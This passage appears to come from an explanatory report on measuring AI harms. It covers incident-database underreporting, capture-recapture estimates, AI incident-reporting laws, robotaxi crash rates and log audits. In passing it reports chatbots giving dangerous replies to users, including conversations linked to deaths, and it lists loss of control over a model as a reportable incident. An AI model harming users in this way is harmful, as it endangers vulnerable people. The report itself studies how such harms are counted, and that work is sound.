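A useful check is to calculate how much the share of cases recorded would have to change to explain the whole trend. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would explain a 50% increase in recorded cases, and a single television story might cause that. A fiftyfold increase would require a rise from 1% to 50%, which is harder to believe. But the check is weak when the share recorded at the start is very low, as the surge in thyroxine reports in New Zealand showed.

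The recording of incidents can also fall. Verizon, a telecoms company, publishes an annual study of data breaches using cases that investigators, insurers and police forces send it. Its count of breaches at large financial firms dropped from 117 to 50 in a year, while the total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the drop mostly reflects noise and changes in who contributed data. They declined to classify the trends in AI-enabled attacks on such firms and in deepfake scams. MIT, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, likewise advises people to treat trends in those reports as indicative and to check them against other evidence.

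### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with lists of patients.

Suppose one list has 40 cases of a harm, another has 60, and 12 cases appear on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all cases, its 60 cases are 30% of the total, so the total is

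40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different people, so an estimated 112 are on neither list. Because only 12 people are on both, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 120 to 280.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers badly violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 cases and the press covers 80 of them. One database includes 40 of those 80, and the other independently includes 60. On average they will share 30 cases, and the formula gives 40 × 60 / 30 = 80. That is a good estimate of how many cases the newspapers covered, but it misses the other 120.

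The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably have this problem, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially. Even if they used different newspapers, both would tend to find the same cases, the ones that are easy to find. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, and a death linked to ChatGPT is likely to appear on any list.

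Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. A hospital's list of living patients and a law firm's list of bereaved families would share hardly anyone, because most people on one could not be on the other. If lists of 40 and 60 cases shared only two, the estimate would be 1,200. Failing to notice that two entries describe the same person also inflates the estimate.

Correcting for missing cases widened the measured difference in a study of whether people who served in the Gulf War were more likely to develop ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The recorded rates were 0.57 per 100,000 a year among deployed personnel and 0.38 among the rest, a ratio of 1.5. But one of the lists had captured only 34% of the known cases among deployed personnel, compared with 62% among the others. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) estimates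 the missing cases and puts the rates at 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of about 1.7, so the uneven recording had hidden part of the difference. Six versions of the statistical model gave totals between 40 and 53 cases for the deployed group, so the result still depends on which version is used.

Researchers have also used overlapping reports to estimate migrant deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) groups incidents by period or region and estimates missing incidents and missing deaths separately, because one shipwreck may kill two people or 200. AI databases also need to separate the number of incidents from the number of people harmed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying capture-recapture to the incomplete logs of AI agents, but all of its data are synthetic.

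The current lists of chatbot deaths are too short as well as too similar. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries about individuals for 2025, and the cleaned OECD data had three. The estimated total would be nine if they shared two cases, but 18 if they shared one. A list from hospital staff and a list from a population survey would be much better, if someone trustworthy could see the names on both and match them.

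### What the reporting laws will collect

Mandatory reporting addresses the selection more directly, by pushing the chance that an event is recorded towards 100% for a defined set of events. The main new laws cover very few of the harms in the public record.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, must report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, companies normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, ten if somebody died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authorities must pass the reports to the Commission, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish them. The company also judges whether its own system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, even though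 it has the most to lose from finding that it did.

Draft guidance from the European Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. An amending law adopted in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, did not change that date, but it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 binds. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A death linked to ChatGPT is more likely to be reported under that duty, and those reports needn't be published either.

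California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. The law covers catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so a teenager's suicide would not normally qualify.

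The statute exempts the reports from California's public records law (reproduced by Counsel Stack). The state must instead produce an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summary will not identify the AI models involved (CalMatters, 2025). Anonymised totals also can't be used for the two-list method, because nobody outside the agency can check which incidents are already in another database.

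New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is the only one of these laws aimed at the kind of conversation that led to the lawsuits. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state will post the data online.

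| Law | Who reports | What they report | Starts | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | No publication required |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | January 2027 | No publication required |
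| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | July 2027 | Data posted online |

None of them supplies a denominator. The first three collect extreme events, which are the most likely to become public anyway. SB 243 covers something routine, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* limits the report to the listed items, which do not include the number of users. A total of 100,000 referrals could mean 100,000 people who each saw one or 1,000 people who each saw 100, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. A company that improved its detection of suicidal users would report more referrals and might look more dangerous. Adding the number of users and the number of different people referred would make the figures far more useful and would take the companies almost no work.

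Compulsory reporting can also discourage honesty. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work for both learning and holding companies to account, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes. They suggest running a separate system for each purpose. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

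Using several reporting channels produces duplicate reports. In the wildlife-strike data, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted. If the channels are reasonably independent, researchers can use this overlap to estimate how many strikes nobody reported.

### Automated cars

Automated driving shows what chatbot data might look like under better rules, because crash reports are mandatory and exposure can be roughly measured. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has ordered certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes. For cars that drive themselves, the order applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash involved, for example, a death, a hospital admission, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian.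 Some crashes that only damage property count too. The company must report the crash regardless of who was at fault and whether a victim complains.

Mengesha and colleagues combined these reports with their own estimates of mileage:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | Up 90% |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | Up 228% |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | Down 42% |

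The risk per mile for self-driving cars appears to have fallen by about 40%, even though a headline saying that their crashes had nearly doubled would have been true. Most of the crashes damaged property and injured nobody.

The mileage estimate is less reliable than the crash count. For 2025 the researchers started with Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, which had announced reaching 100 million and 200 million miles. They scaled up to the whole industry by averaging two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate miles is partly circular, because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often as everyone else's. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the 49% figure and about 7.5 using only the 68% figure. Both are below the 2024 rate, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

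In June 2025, NHTSA also changed the order so that companies no longer had to report crashes that caused nothing but property damage of less than about $1,000. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from leaving out these minor crashes.

Comparing these cars with human drivers is harder, because here it is the human drivers' crashes that are underreported. A robotaxi company must report minor collisions that most people would settle between themselves. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes, and about a third of their injury crashes, are never reported to the police. Comparing robotaxi reports with police statistics would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

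Waymo's own researchers tried to correct for this by adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes and matching them to the places where Waymo operates. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, they found about 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims are selected too, but the selection mostly cancels out if people are about as likely to claim against Waymo as against another driver.

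Waymo has an interest in both results. Outsiders can check its crashes against NHTSA's public data, but they have to trust its mileage figures. The results don't apply to other companies' cars, and they can't show whether automated cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have about 1.3 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so even the whole industry's 187 million miles in 2025 would have produced only two or three deaths at that rate.

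News coverage leaves a very different impression, because it consists mostly of individual crashes. Probably the best known happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The case also exposed a weakness of compulsory reporting, because Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The case is good evidence of how Cruise treated its regulator, but a single crash is little help in estimating how often robotaxis injure people.

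The same order covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need human supervision, but the data on them are much weaker. Comparable figures for miles driven with the system switched on are not publicly available for every manufacturer. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash also learns of many crashes that a rival would discover only through a customer's complaint, so having better sensors can make a company's cars appear more dangerous.

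### Log audits, patient registries and surveys

A chatbot company can also measure its full exposure by counting its conversations. Mengesha and colleagues think that measuring harms too private or diffuse for incident reports requires company data and population surveys. An independent auditor could count the dangerous replies in a random sample of conversations, much as both sides could count copied articles in the court-ordered sample of ChatGPT conversations.

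The rarer dangerous replies are, the more conversations an auditor must review. To measure a rate of about one in 10,000 to within 20%, an auditor would need nearly a million conversations. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Software would have to do most of the sorting, and its mistakes could badly distort the estimate. If clinicians read 3,000 of the conversations that the software had passed as safe and found nothing wrong, up to one in 1,000 of all the conversations it passed could still contain a dangerous reply, which is ten times the rate the auditor set out to measure. It would help if clinicians spent most of their time on borderline conversations, but they would still have to check some of the apparently safe ones.

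Privacy is the more serious objection. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names does not reliably hide the identity of someone who describes his job, town and divorce. Auditors could work on the company's own computers and take away only totals, but the company would then control the equipment and probably pay the auditors. At a minimum, someone independent of the company should draw the sample and define a dangerous reply before seeing any results.

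Audits also depend on which records companies keep. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an AI agent's written reasoning. They propose that developers keep activity logs and show them to investigators on request, but acknowledge that this must be balanced against privacy. Keeping every log for years would make audits easier, but it would also make a data breach much worse.

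A patient registry would sample people instead of conversations. Every clinic in a region could ask each patient with a first psychotic episode the same questions about chatbot use, whether or not the doctor suspected a connection. Publicity would then have much less effect on which patients doctors ask. A region of one million people would have about 250 such patients a year, which is manageable, but finding enough heavy chatbot users to study might take several years. Like the Vanderbilt records, the registry would miss people who never sought treatment. Patients might also refuse to take part if they thought lawyers could obtain their answers. Doctors who earn fees as expert witnesses for either side should not decide which cases count.

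Population surveys can reach people who have never seen a doctor, a lawyer or a reporter, though not people who have died. They already provide useful estimates of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. For rare harms, however, surveys have the same problem with false alarms as OpenAI's screening software. A survey of 10,000 people might include one person who had suffered a chatbot-related delusion and 50 who ticked the wrong box.

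For common harms that seldom make the news, surveys could measure both the share of people harmed and the share of victims who complain, which no incident database can do. If 300 of 10,000 respondents said they had lost money by following a chatbot's advice, and three of those 300 had complained to anyone, the measured rate of harm would be 3% and the rate of complaint among victims would be 1%. Both figures would still rely on people's own judgments of what the chatbot had cost them, and a company that paid for the survey could lower the measured rate of harm by asking only about losses above $1,000.
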